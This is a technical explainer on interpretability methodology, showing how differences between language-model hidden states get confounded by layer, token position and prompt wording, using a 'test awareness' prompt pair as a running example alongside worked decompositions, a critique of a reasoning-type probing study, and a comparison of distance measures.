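# Attributing differences in language-model hidden states to layer, token position and prompt wording

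## What a hidden state is and what changes it

A hidden state is the vector, or list of numbers, that a large language model holds for one piece of the text after one stage of its computation. Anyone who runs the model can save these vectors and study them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, often compare hidden states under two conditions. For instance, a researcher might use one prompt that mentions a test and another that does not, find that the vectors differ, and conclude that the difference shows an awareness of being tested. Researchers often use the same kind of argument to support claims about concepts and strategies.

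A difference between two hidden states can be measured correctly but attributed to the wrong cause. The two vectors may come from different layers, from different token positions, or from prompts that differ in length and layout as well as in the property under study. Any of these is enough to make the vectors differ, because of how a model builds a hidden state.

### How a model builds the state

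Nearly all large language models are transformers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up each token in a learned table of vectors, called the embedding table, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger one, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

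Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. For the token at position t, the attention part computes a query vector, and for every token up to and including t it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Tokens after t get no weight, a restriction called the causal mask. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) expresses it by running the sums from 1 to t. The feed-forward part then works on position t alone, so one token can affect another's vector only through attention.

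Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Write h(prompt, ℓ, t) for the hidden state after layer ℓ at position t, with ℓ = 0 for the vector that enters the first layer. In slightly different symbols, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

h(prompt, ℓ, t) = h(prompt, ℓ − 1, t) + attention output + feed-forward output

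After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token.

This running sum is usually called the residual stream, a term from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that information stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, and that the vector at one token often stores information about other tokens. A state at the word "of" may therefore contain a lot of information about the words before it. The vectors also grow as the layers add to them. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) reports that they grow more than a hundredfold on average in GPT-2.

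Some recent models work differently. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four vectors per token and mixes them at every layer, so a researcher who reports "the hidden state" has to say which of the four it is or how they combined them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such multi-stream models, warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes designs without a running sum, in which each part of a layer draws on a list of the embedding and the separate outputs of all earlier parts. The notation h(prompt, ℓ, t) assumes one vector per token and layer, so it needs amending for these models.

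### Two prompts of unequal length

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that it is being tested, and writes two prompts:

- Plain prompt: "Complete the sentence. The Colosseum is in the city of"
- Test prompt: "Complete the sentence. This is a test. The Colosseum is in the city of"

If every word and every full stop counts as one token, the plain prompt has 11 tokens and the test prompt has 16. (Real tokenizers may split "Colosseum", which would change only the counts.) The researcher saves the state after layer 20 at the last token of each prompt, computes h(test, 20, 16) − h(plain, 20, 11), and calls the result a direction for test awareness.

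Researchers commonly read hidden states at the last token of the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies when certain system prompts bring back a behaviour that a model learned in fine-tuning. It also uses the last token, because the hidden state there can draw on the whole prompt and comes before any word of the reply.

Subtracting the hidden states of two different prompts is practically certain to give a nonzero result. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts lead to different final states at the last token with probability one. They also tested real models on 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two identical last-token states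 in any layer they examined. The smallest distance between two states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Since a stray comma would change the state just as a different concept would, the existence of a difference is no evidence about its meaning.

### What one changes and where one reads

Three factors can make two hidden states differ: prompt wording, layer and token position. They are not the same kind of thing.

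Prompt wording is an input to the model. A researcher changes it by writing another prompt and running the model again, so the two runs form an experiment in which the wording is the treatment and the hidden state is the outcome. Layer and token position are locations within a single run. One run on the test prompt produces states at all 16 positions in every layer, and reading layer 30 instead of layer 20 changes nothing in the model. "The effect of the added sentence on the state at layer 20" is therefore a causal claim, while "the effect of layer" describes how one computation proceeds, since the vector at layer 30 is the vector at layer 20 plus what the next ten layers added.

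A researcher can read the hidden state at any token position, just as at any layer, but moving a given word to another position requires editing the prompt.

### Three meanings of position

"The same position" can mean the same index (the 6th token), the same role (the name of the landmark, or the last token before the answer), or a position that holds the same token. The two prompts show how easily positions that match in one of these senses can differ in another.

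| States compared | Index | Role | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th token of each prompt | same | different | "Colosseum" and "is" |
| Landmark in each prompt | 6 and 11 | same | same |
| Last token of each prompt | 11 and 16 | same | same |
| Landmark in the plain prompt and in a copy about the Louvre | same | same | "Colosseum" and "Louvre" |
| The two uses of "is" in the test prompt | 6 and 12 | different | same |

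Researchers who compare prompts of different lengths usually want to match tokens by role, so they need a rule for finding the tokens that play each role. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) locates a cue word by its span of characters in each prompt and averages the hidden states over the tokens in that span. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a schema for a whole dataset that marks which stretches of text play the same role in every example.

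Carefully chosen prompts can vary a name's token, index and role separately. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes the token but keeps the index and role. Starting with "Mary and John" changes the index of each name, but Mary still receives the milk. If Mary gives the milk in the second sentence, the names in the first keep their indices but swap roles.

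### Four parts of wording

Wording covers everything in the input text that a researcher can vary, and it helps to split it into content, style, format and length. Content is what the text states or asks, and style is how it is phrased. "This is a test" and "Heads up, just testing you" have much the same content but differ in style. Format is how the text is arranged, through features such as line breaks, brackets, chat-template markers or a separate system message. Length is the number of tokens.

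The sentence in the running example changes the prompt's content and length together, and also its style, by adding a second short declarative sentence. A better pair holds more of this fixed. *StateSwap* (2026) compares prompts that ask a model to pick the correct option in a multiple-choice question with prompts that ask it to eliminate the wrong ones, keeping the question, options and language the same. *StateSwap* also describes preliminary work comparing English and Chinese instructions. Those states stayed easy to classify from the shallow layers to the deep ones, plausibly because the two languages differ in vocabulary and syntax throughout. A classifier that succeeds at every depth on such a pair is probably detecting the language. Even the better-matched pair does not guarantee that the state encodes only the framing.

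A hidden state partly reflects what the question is about, so *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* averages its similarity scores over a set of questions. Averaging reduces variation from question to question, but it cannot remove a difference that accompanies every question, such as five extra tokens in one of the system prompts.

### States before the first differing token are identical

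At layer 0, a state depends only on the token and possibly its index. At each later layer, the causal mask makes the state at position t depend only on states at positions up to t in the layer below. If two prompts start with the same k tokens, their states at those k positions are therefore the same at layer 0, then at layer 1, and so on through the last layer.

In the running example, the first four tokens match and the fifth is "The" in one prompt and "This" in the other, so h(test, ℓ, t) = h(plain, ℓ, t) for every layer and for t from 1 to 4. Readings at those positions therefore cannot show test awareness. If the researcher had put "This is a test." at the end of the prompt, the states at "Colosseum" would match too, whatever the model does with the sentence afterwards. The first token attends only to itself, so its state is the same in every prompt that opens with that token. Its values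 are often unusually large.

DeepSeek's serving system relies on the same property. It stores the attention data for an opening that many requests share and reuses it, which works only because later text cannot alter that data. On real hardware, hidden states for a shared opening match only up to rounding error, because the result of adding floating-point numbers depends on their order, and the order can vary with the other prompts in a batch. DeepSeek wrote special routines to make each token's output identical to the last bit wherever it is in a batch. Anyone comparing prompts can use the shared opening to check their code. A difference there well above rounding error points to a mistake in the set-up, such as an off-by-one index or a start token that only one prompt received.

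### The embedding layer holds the token and sometimes its index

At layer 0 no attention has taken place, so the state cannot contain information from the rest of the prompt. Models such as GPT-2 add a learned position vector to the token's embedding, which *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) writes as p_t. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. This method adds no position vector to the input, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes.

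Both prompts in the example end in "of". In a rotary model, their last-token states at layer 0 are identical. In GPT-2, they differ by exactly p₁₆ − p₁₁, the difference between the two position embeddings. Inserting any five tokens before "of" in the shorter prompt would produce the same difference.

*TokDrift* (2025) covers the reverse case, changing the naming style and spacing of program code without changing what the code does. The researchers compared states at the last token of each altered stretch. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, began near 0 at the input layer, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output. The low starting value would be expected if the changes put different tokens there, and we can infer little from it about how the model processes the code.

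Hidden states in later layers contain information about a token's index even with rotary encoding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this information to two sources, the causal mask and the residual stream. The mask contributes because later tokens spread their attention over more tokens. If all attention scores were equal, the last token of the plain prompt would give each token a weight of 1/11, and the last token of the test prompt would give each 1/16. The study estimates each source's share by removing the mask and measuring how much information about the index remains. The split is approximate because removing the mask also changes the hidden states.

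### Adding a word moves every later token

The inserted sentence moves "Colosseum" from index 6 to index 11 and the final "of" from 11 to 16. The final "of" is still five tokens after "Colosseum", so the rotation between them is unchanged. But its distance from "sentence" in the opening instruction grows from 8 to 13, and it has five more tokens to attend to. The change in wording therefore also changes the position, even though the researcher read the last token both times.

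Swapping one word for another can do the same if the tokenizer splits the new word into more tokens. Such effects can be large enough to create an apparent finding. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) examined a proposed link between number tokens and animal names in language models. In two Qwen models, averaging scores per token produced a positive association for multi-digit numbers, but it disappeared once the analysis controlled for the width of the number. The paper measured output scores rather than hidden states, but comparisons of hidden states are open to the same error.

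### Probe, subtraction and patching

Researchers analyse pairs like these with three main tools. The first is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to predict a label, here "test" or "plain", from hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cautions that a probe can score well just by inferring which position a state came from. The second is subtraction, in which researchers subtract one prompt's state from another's and treat the difference as representing whatever distinguishes the prompts. The third is activation patching, in which they run the model on one prompt, replace chosen hidden states with those saved from another, and measure how the output changes. For example, they might replace the plain prompt's last-token state, at index 11, with the test prompt's, computed at index 16, and check whether the logit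 for "Rome" changes.

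## Checking whether a comparison can separate the three factors

A researcher can find out which explanations a comparison leaves open before training a probe or subtracting anything. This takes a list of what differs between the two hidden states. For the running example, h(test, 20, 16) − h(plain, 20, 11), the list looks like this:

| Factor | Plain prompt | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 20 | 20 |
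| Token | "of" | "of" |
| Role | last token | last token |
| Index | 11 | 16 |
| Length | 11 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Content | no mention of a test | mentions a test |
| Style | no short declarative sentence | one short declarative sentence |

The layer, token and role match, so they cannot explain the difference. The index, length, content and style all differ, so any of them can explain it, but the researcher was only interested in content.

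In a larger study, the list should also include each prompt's dataset, template and system message and, for multiple-choice questions, the number of options. It should contain only things that are fixed before the model computes the hidden state. It should leave out the length of the model's reply, because if the hidden state affects that length, adjusting for it can remove the property under study.

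### Aliased factors

A difference within one pair of prompts might average out over many pairs. To check, the researcher makes a table with one row per saved state and one column per factor, and counts how often each combination of values occurs. If every prompt that mentions a test has 16 tokens and every other prompt has 11, two of the four combinations of content and length never occur, so the two factors are aliased, meaning their effects cannot be separated.

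Confounding is a term from the statistics of experiments. NIST's handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes it as losing the ability to estimate some effects separately. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives an example from chemistry in which two runs use a temperature of 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and two use 200 degrees with 1.5%. The difference in average yield between the two pairs is the estimate for both the effect of lowering the temperature and the effect of adding catalyst. Repeating the runs makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show which change caused the difference. Ten thousand more prompts built like the Colosseum pair would have the same limitation.

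Three factors can be tied together even when no two of them are aliased. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* tests whether the attention score between tokens i and j depends on their indices or only on the distance i − j. Any two of i, j and i − j determine the third, so the researchers gave every distance its own free parameter and attributed to absolute position only what i and j explained beyond that. Rotary encoding affects the score through a sum of cosines, which a straight line in the distance fits badly. Had they used one, some of the effect of distance would have looked like an effect of absolute position.

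Neuroscientists who decode conditions from brain scans have the same problem. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) notes that it "remains ambiguous which source of information drives decoding performance". In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, the researchers predicted the drinking label from brain structure and, as a check, from sex alone and from recruitment site alone. Someone working with hidden states can likewise try to predict the label "test" or "plain" from length, index and format, without using the states. A perfect score means that the label is aliased with something on that list, and a score between chance and perfect means that they partly overlap. The check covers only the factors that the researcher thought to list.

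### Position means and context means

When a dataset does contain all the combinations, a researcher can split each hidden state into parts. Song and Zhong did this for position and context, where a context is a whole input sequence. Take C sequences of T tokens each, and write h(c, t) for the state of sequence c at index t in some fixed layer. Then

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

where

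- μ is the average of h(c, t) over all sequences and all indices, called the global mean
- pos(t) is the average of h(c, t) over all sequences at index t, minus μ
- ctx(c) is the average of h(c, t) over all indices in sequence c, minus μ
- resid(c, t) is whatever is left over

All four parts are vectors of the same size as the hidden state. Song and Zhong compute them separately within each layer, so the layer is fixed within the formula.

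The formula has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, a standard method that compares averages to divide the variation in an outcome among several factors. Here the outcome is the hidden state, and the factors are position and context. The parts pos(t) and ctx(c) are the main effects, meaning the average effect of each factor alone. The residual contains any interaction between the factors, along with everything else specific to one sequence at one index, such as the token there. Song and Zhong call the residual "not negligible" and leave a closer study of it to later work.

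Two factors can leave a small residual even if their effects are not additive, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests for these two properties separately. It measures how much of the variance the task and the current token together leave unexplained, then uses an analysis of variance to test whether their contributions are additive.

The split works because every sequence has a state at every index. If a researcher saves only the last token's state from each prompt in the Colosseum example, they have states for "test, 16" and "plain, 11" but not for the other two combinations, so the difference between the position means is the same as the difference between the context means. Shared templates can also mix effects. If the 12th token is a line break in every prompt, pos(12) includes the effects of both the line break and being 12th.

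Song and Zhong measure the size of the position part by dividing the operator norm of the position means by the operator norm of the centred states (the states minus μ). The operator norm measures how far a set of vectors extends along its strongest direction, so the ratio is not a share of variance. Averaged over layers, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 (2019) and 0.14 for Llama 2 (2023) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For Llama 2 it also depended on the text: it was 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on code from GitHub. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding and GPT-2 does not, which may explain much of the gap, but the models also differ in size and training data.

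*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that in the newer rotary models Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, the index affects attention scores most for the first five tokens. The effect is about a quarter as large for the next seven tokens, half that for the following thirteen, and small after that. These figures describe attention scores, so they can't be compared with the 0.84 and 0.14, but they suggest that a shift from index 11 to 16 falls within the range where position still matters.

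Song and Zhong also found that the position and context parts were nearly at right angles. The average cosine similarity between the two parts was about 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 2 on the same web text, compared with roughly 0.1 for random vectors. So in GPT-2, subtracting the position means would remove little of the context means. This does not help with an aliased dataset, because the researcher cannot compute the two sets of means separately.

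### Eight readings along one direction

The arithmetic is easier to follow with single numbers than with vectors. Suppose a researcher picks a direction and takes the dot product of each hidden state with it, which gives one reading per state. Wording A is the plain prompt and wording B the test prompt. Positions 1 and 2 are two roles, say the landmark and the last token, and the researcher reads two layers. These readings are invented:

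| | Position 1, layer 1 | Position 2, layer 1 | Position 1, layer 2 | Position 2, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Wording B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

Subtracting the value for wording A at position 1 and layer 1 from the value for wording B at position 2 and layer 2 gives 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0. All three factors changed, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the 5.0 comes from the wording.

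One way to answer is to start from the 1.0 and change one factor at a time until the reading is 6.0. If the wording changes first, the reading goes from 1.0 to 1.5, and wording accounts for 0.5. If it changes last, the reading goes from 4.0 to 6.0, and wording accounts for 2.0. There are six possible orders:

| Order of changes | Wording | Position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, position, layer | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
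| Wording, layer, position | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Position, wording, layer | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Position, layer, wording | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer, wording, position | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Layer, position, wording | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Every row adds up to 5.0, and so do the averages, which game theorists call Shapley values. The averages assign a fifth of the difference to wording, but that share depends on the convention of averaging over orders. Changing each factor on its own from the starting point gives 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, or 3.5 in total. The other 1.5 appears only when all three have changed, and averaging over the orders divides it equally, 0.5 to each factor. Nothing about the model requires an equal division. A researcher could just as reasonably average the effect of wording over the four combinations of layer and token position, which gives (0.5 +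 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 4 = 0.875 rather than 1.0.

The main finding here is the interaction, since the test sentence raises the reading by 0.5 at three of the four places but by 2.0 at the last token in layer 2. A researcher should report all four increases, because neither 1.0 nor 0.875 is the effect of wording at any of these places.

Song and Zhong's formula shows the same pattern. In layer 1, the residuals are all zero because wording adds 0.5 at both positions. In layer 2, the residuals are +0.375 for wording A at position 1 and wording B at position 2, and −0.375 for the other two combinations.

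Counting combinations two factors at a time can miss a problem of this kind. Suppose the researcher had saved only four readings, with wording B at position 1 in layer 1 and at position 2 in layer 2, and wording A at the other two combinations of position and layer. Each wording then occurs once with each position and once with each layer, so no pair of factors is aliased. The average is 3.75 for B and 2.5 for A, a difference of 1.25, whereas the full set of eight readings gives 0.875. The extra 0.375 is an interaction between position and layer, which the researcher cannot separate from the effect of wording using these four readings. The NIST handbook page describes the same arrangement, in which the interaction of two factors is confounded with the main effect of a third. Researchers studying hidden states rarely have a reason to accept this confounding, since they need only two runs to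 get all eight readings.

Interactions also occur in trained models. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the hidden states of 78 English word forms that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", into a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class and an interaction. Each word form occurred at least ten times in each class, in different sentences. To keep variation between sentences out of the interaction, the researchers divided the occurrences into two halves, computed the parts in each half and took the dot product of the two estimates. Variation that differs at random between the halves then tends to cancel.

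Across six models, and in a second set of words that occur as both subjects and objects, the interaction made up less than 1% of the word-by-class structure at layer 0 and between 5% and 24% by the last layer. Those percentages exclude variation between sentences. The interaction accounts for 2% to 8% of all variation in a token's state. A small interaction needs cautious interpretation because it can appear even when the language has none. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, some without an interaction. For those languages, networks with a nonlinear activation function still showed a tiny interaction in 45% of runs, although the test's false-positive rate should be about 5%.

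They then removed the average noun-verb difference from every state in the largest model of each family, and trained a classifier for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The classifiers were right 90% to 94% of the time, against about 50% with shuffled labels. So removing a factor's average effect does not remove the factor when its effect varies from word to word.

### Three reasoning types from three datasets

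Regressing out an unwanted factor is a common remedy for confounding, and it fails when that factor is aliased with the label. The clearest recent case is a study of whether language models have separate internal states for separate kinds of reasoning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave the model Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, 250 of each type:

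- Deductive tasks, which apply rules to reach a necessary conclusion, came from the dataset LogiQA 2.0.
- Inductive tasks, which generalise from observed patterns, came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
- Abductive tasks, which look for the best explanation of some observations, came from αNLI.

They saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the type. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was right every time. Many researchers would take this as evidence that the model represents the three types separately.

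Sahoo and colleagues suspected the format of the tasks instead. A probe for the source dataset also scored 100%, which was inevitable because the two probes had the same targets under different names. They then used a regression to predict the hidden states from each task's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions and retrained the probe on what remained. It scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format accounts for the whole separation.

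The conclusion does not follow, because each of the three reasoning types matched exactly one dataset. For example, every deductive task came from LogiQA, and every LogiQA task counted as deductive. In the regression, the three columns for source are therefore identical to three columns for reasoning type. The regression predicts nearly the average state for each type, and subtracting those predictions leaves three groups with practically the same average. When the group averages are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression has weights of zero and does no better than guessing.

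The regression would remove a clean signal for the type of reasoning as well as a signal for format, so the probe would fall to chance whether the model's states contained only the first or only the second. Since the score would be 33.5% in both cases, it is not evidence for either. The study does show that the original 100% cannot support a claim about reasoning, because this dataset cannot separate the effect of reasoning type from that of source.

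Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on option count and response length alone to future work. That would be a fairer test, but still inconclusive. Only the abductive tasks have two options, so option count completely separates them from the rest. Response length is an outcome of the model's processing, so it does not belong on the list. If the probe still succeeded after that regression, differences in topic and vocabulary between the datasets could explain why.

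They also reported that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This seems inconsistent with the design, because answering "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four is right on 500 of the 750 tasks. When they kept only the four-option tasks, the probe still separated deductive from inductive almost perfectly, so option count cannot be the whole explanation. However, each label still corresponded to a single source in that comparison.

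Two other tests in the study do not depend on the regression. In the first, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the best match was the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, although the figure is above chance. In the second, they added the difference between two types' average hidden states to the model's hidden states as it worked on tasks it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size (p = 0.286). With at most 15 tasks, this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

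A better dataset would break the link between source and type. Sahoo and colleagues suggest writing all three types of task in one format, or looking for different types of reasoning within a single dataset.

### Varying two factors independently

The simplest design that separates two factors uses every combination of two values of each. Shu (2026) calls such a set of four prompts a four-corner group (*Shared Relations, Specific Choices*). One kind of prompt states the colours of two people, for example that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and contains a question about one of them. Within a group, only the two colours vary, while the names, sentence frame and person asked about stay the same.

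Let a be +1 or −1 for the colour of one person, and b the same for the other. The four vectors then split exactly into

h(a, b) = μ + aA + bB + abI

where A and B are the main effects of the two colours and I is their interaction. The researcher gets them by adding and subtracting the corners:

A = [h(+,+) + h(+,−) − h(−,+) − h(−,−)] / 4

I = [h(+,+) − h(+,−) − h(−,+) + h(−,−)] / 4

Shu reports the squared length of I divided by the summed squared lengths of A, B and I. For layer 2 of the worked example, with wording and position as the factors, this share would be about 6%. Shu applied the formula to the output of the attention part, before the model adds it to the residual stream, so the results describe one contribution to the hidden state and not the whole of it. The share of the interaction at the token position where the prompt names the person asked about was as follows:

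| Model | Shallow layer | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9.5% | 48.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.9% | 82.5% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.1% | 65.0% | 42.3% |

The product ab is +1 when the two people have the same colour and −1 when they differ. In the middle layers of Qwen and Llama, most of the variation therefore depended on whether the colours matched, and less on either colour alone. Changing one person's colour moved the vector in partly opposite directions depending on the other person's colour, with cosine similarities of −0.38, −0.82 and −0.60 in the three models. A researcher who kept Niko blue would have found a direction for Lina's colour that was partly reversed when Niko was red. In a comparison task on grammatical number, the interaction stayed below 10% at every depth Shu sampled.

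The result also depends on which token position the researcher reads. In the deep layers, the interaction's share was only 15% to 19% at the next token position, where the model predicts its answer. Between the middle and the deep layer, the interaction at that position grew in absolute size in GPT-2 and Qwen, but its share fell because the main effects grew faster.

Adding a third factor doubles the number of prompts. Shu also varied which person the question was about. This made eight conditions and allowed Shu to test whether the interaction between the colours depended on the question. It mostly did not, as the part that stayed the same for both questions made up 94%, 87% and 82% of the interaction in the three models.

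For the Colosseum example, a four-corner group could vary the content of the inserted sentence and the index of the last token. The inserted sentence is either "This is a test." or "This is a list.", which have the same number of tokens. Each version appears once unchanged and once with "Read the text below." in front, which moves the final "of" from index 16 to index 21. The researcher subtracts the "list" state from the "test" state at index 16, does the same at index 21, and compares the two results at every layer. If they agree, the effect of the content does not depend on this shift. The effect of the shift remains aliased with the effect of the added words.

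## Comparing states from different layers

Suppose the researcher with the Colosseum prompts finds that the test state and the plain state are ten times as far apart at layer 20 as at layer 10. If all the vectors at layer 20 are also ten times as long, the distance relative to vector length is the same at both layers. The larger distance is then not evidence that the model represents the test more strongly in later layers.

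### Hidden states get longer with depth

The hundredfold growth that Song and Zhong report for GPT-2 is uneven across layers. They ran the model on random sequences of 512 tokens and found that the average vector was 10.92 times as long at layer 1 as at layer 0, and 109.8 times as long at the final layer. The first layer accounts for a factor of about ten, and the other eleven layers together account for another factor of about ten. Since the tokens were random, the growth does not depend on meaningful text.

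Norms grow at different rates in other models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, put average growth in GPT2-XL at about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 4.4 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B. These figures cover only the layers analysed, which probably explains why the GPT-2 figure is so far below 109.8. Researchers should measure growth in their own model, over the layers they are studying.

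*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers an explanation. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the sum has a length of about √L after L layers. The next layer's output must be about that long to change the sum substantially. More generally, if a layer adds a vector that is at right angles to the sum and r times as long, the sum's length grows by a factor of √(1 + r²). Growth of 4.5% per layer would correspond to r ≈ 0.3.

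In most current models, each part of a layer works on a normalised copy of the vector, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes. Doubling a state's length therefore barely changes what the next layer computes from it. Length still matters because the model adds each part's output to the original vector, and a given output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

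### A direction can change its meaning

Every layer adds to the same vector, so the coordinates carry over from one layer to the next, but the model may not use a direction the same way at each layer. For example, layers 11 to 20 can act on a direction present at layer 10 or erase it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes evidence from a small model in which several attention heads remove information that a first-layer head had written. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the vector it is added to changes abruptly halfway through the network.

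A researcher who finds a direction for test awareness at layer 10 has to check it again at layer 20, for example by seeing whether it still separates new test prompts from new plain ones.

Subtracting across layers does have one exact use. For a single prompt and position it leaves only what layers 11 to 20 added, and the researcher can compare this between the two prompts:

[h(test, 20, 16) − h(test, 10, 16)] − [h(plain, 20, 11) − h(plain, 10, 11)]

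This is the interaction between prompt and layer, meaning the difference between what those ten layers added for one prompt and what they added for the other. It still includes the effects of the five extra tokens, and it tends to be larger where the layers add longer vectors.

### Four measures of the same gap

Suppose two prompts produce states a and b. At an earlier layer, both states have length 10 and are 1 apart. At a later layer, both have length 100 and are 10 apart. Suppose the states of many ordinary prompts vary along the line between a and b with a standard deviation of 0.5 at the earlier layer and 2 at the later one.

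| Measure | Earlier layer | Later layer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 1 | 10 | How long the vectors are |
| Relative distance (raw distance / average length) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Whether a and b differ in length or in direction |
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.995 | Any difference in length |
| Whitened distance | 2 | 5 | How large the gap is compared with the vectors |

The gap grew tenfold in raw distance and two and a half times in whitened distance, but did not change in relative distance or cosine. All four results are correct, so a claim that two prompts "separate" in later layers has to specify the measure.

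Raw distance combines a difference in length with a difference in direction:

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cosine)

Two vectors of lengths 100 and 110 that point the same way are also 10 apart, but their cosine similarity is exactly 1.

Cosine similarity can also hide differences between states, because the states of unrelated tokens tend to point in a similar direction. This is partly because a few coordinates have very large values. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract their shared part, (10, 0), it is −1. The centred cosine corrects for this by subtracting the average state from each state first. *From Associations to Activations* does this separately for every model, layer and type of prompt, using the average over its whole vocabulary. The average needs to come from a large reference set, because two different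 states centred on their own average always have a cosine similarity of −1.

Whitened distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, between states a and b is the square root of (a − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − b), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states at that layer. It divides the gap along each principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a few hundred prompts, Σ has no inverse, so *Meaning Contracts* (2026) uses a truncated version that keeps only the leading directions. Whitening also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, which can magnify noise.

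*Beyond Scalars* (2026) instead multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final state into logits. This suits the last few layers, but at layer 10 it leaves out everything the later layers would do with the difference. It can therefore miss an important difference.

### How much of the apparent expansion is length

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) measured distances at successive layers between prompts that were meaningful, unrelated to each other, or made of random tokens. Raw distances generally grew with depth for all three kinds, which the study attributes mainly to the growth in vector length they share. Differences between topics became visible only with the centred cosine. We should therefore expect raw distances to rise with depth for almost any two prompts, including the Colosseum pair.

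*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, where the distance from a state to its nearest neighbours grew much as the states' length did. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared distances between states with differences between the model's predictions. For states from different tokens, variation in length contributed strongly to the raw distance but was only weakly related to how similar the predictions were.

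Discarding length by default, however, could remove the signal a researcher is looking for. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) scores how far hidden states move across layers and over time, and uses the score to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Replacing raw distance with cosine similarity, which ignores length, made the score much worse at this on the Qwen3 reasoning models, in some cases worse than chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine version was sometimes as good or better.

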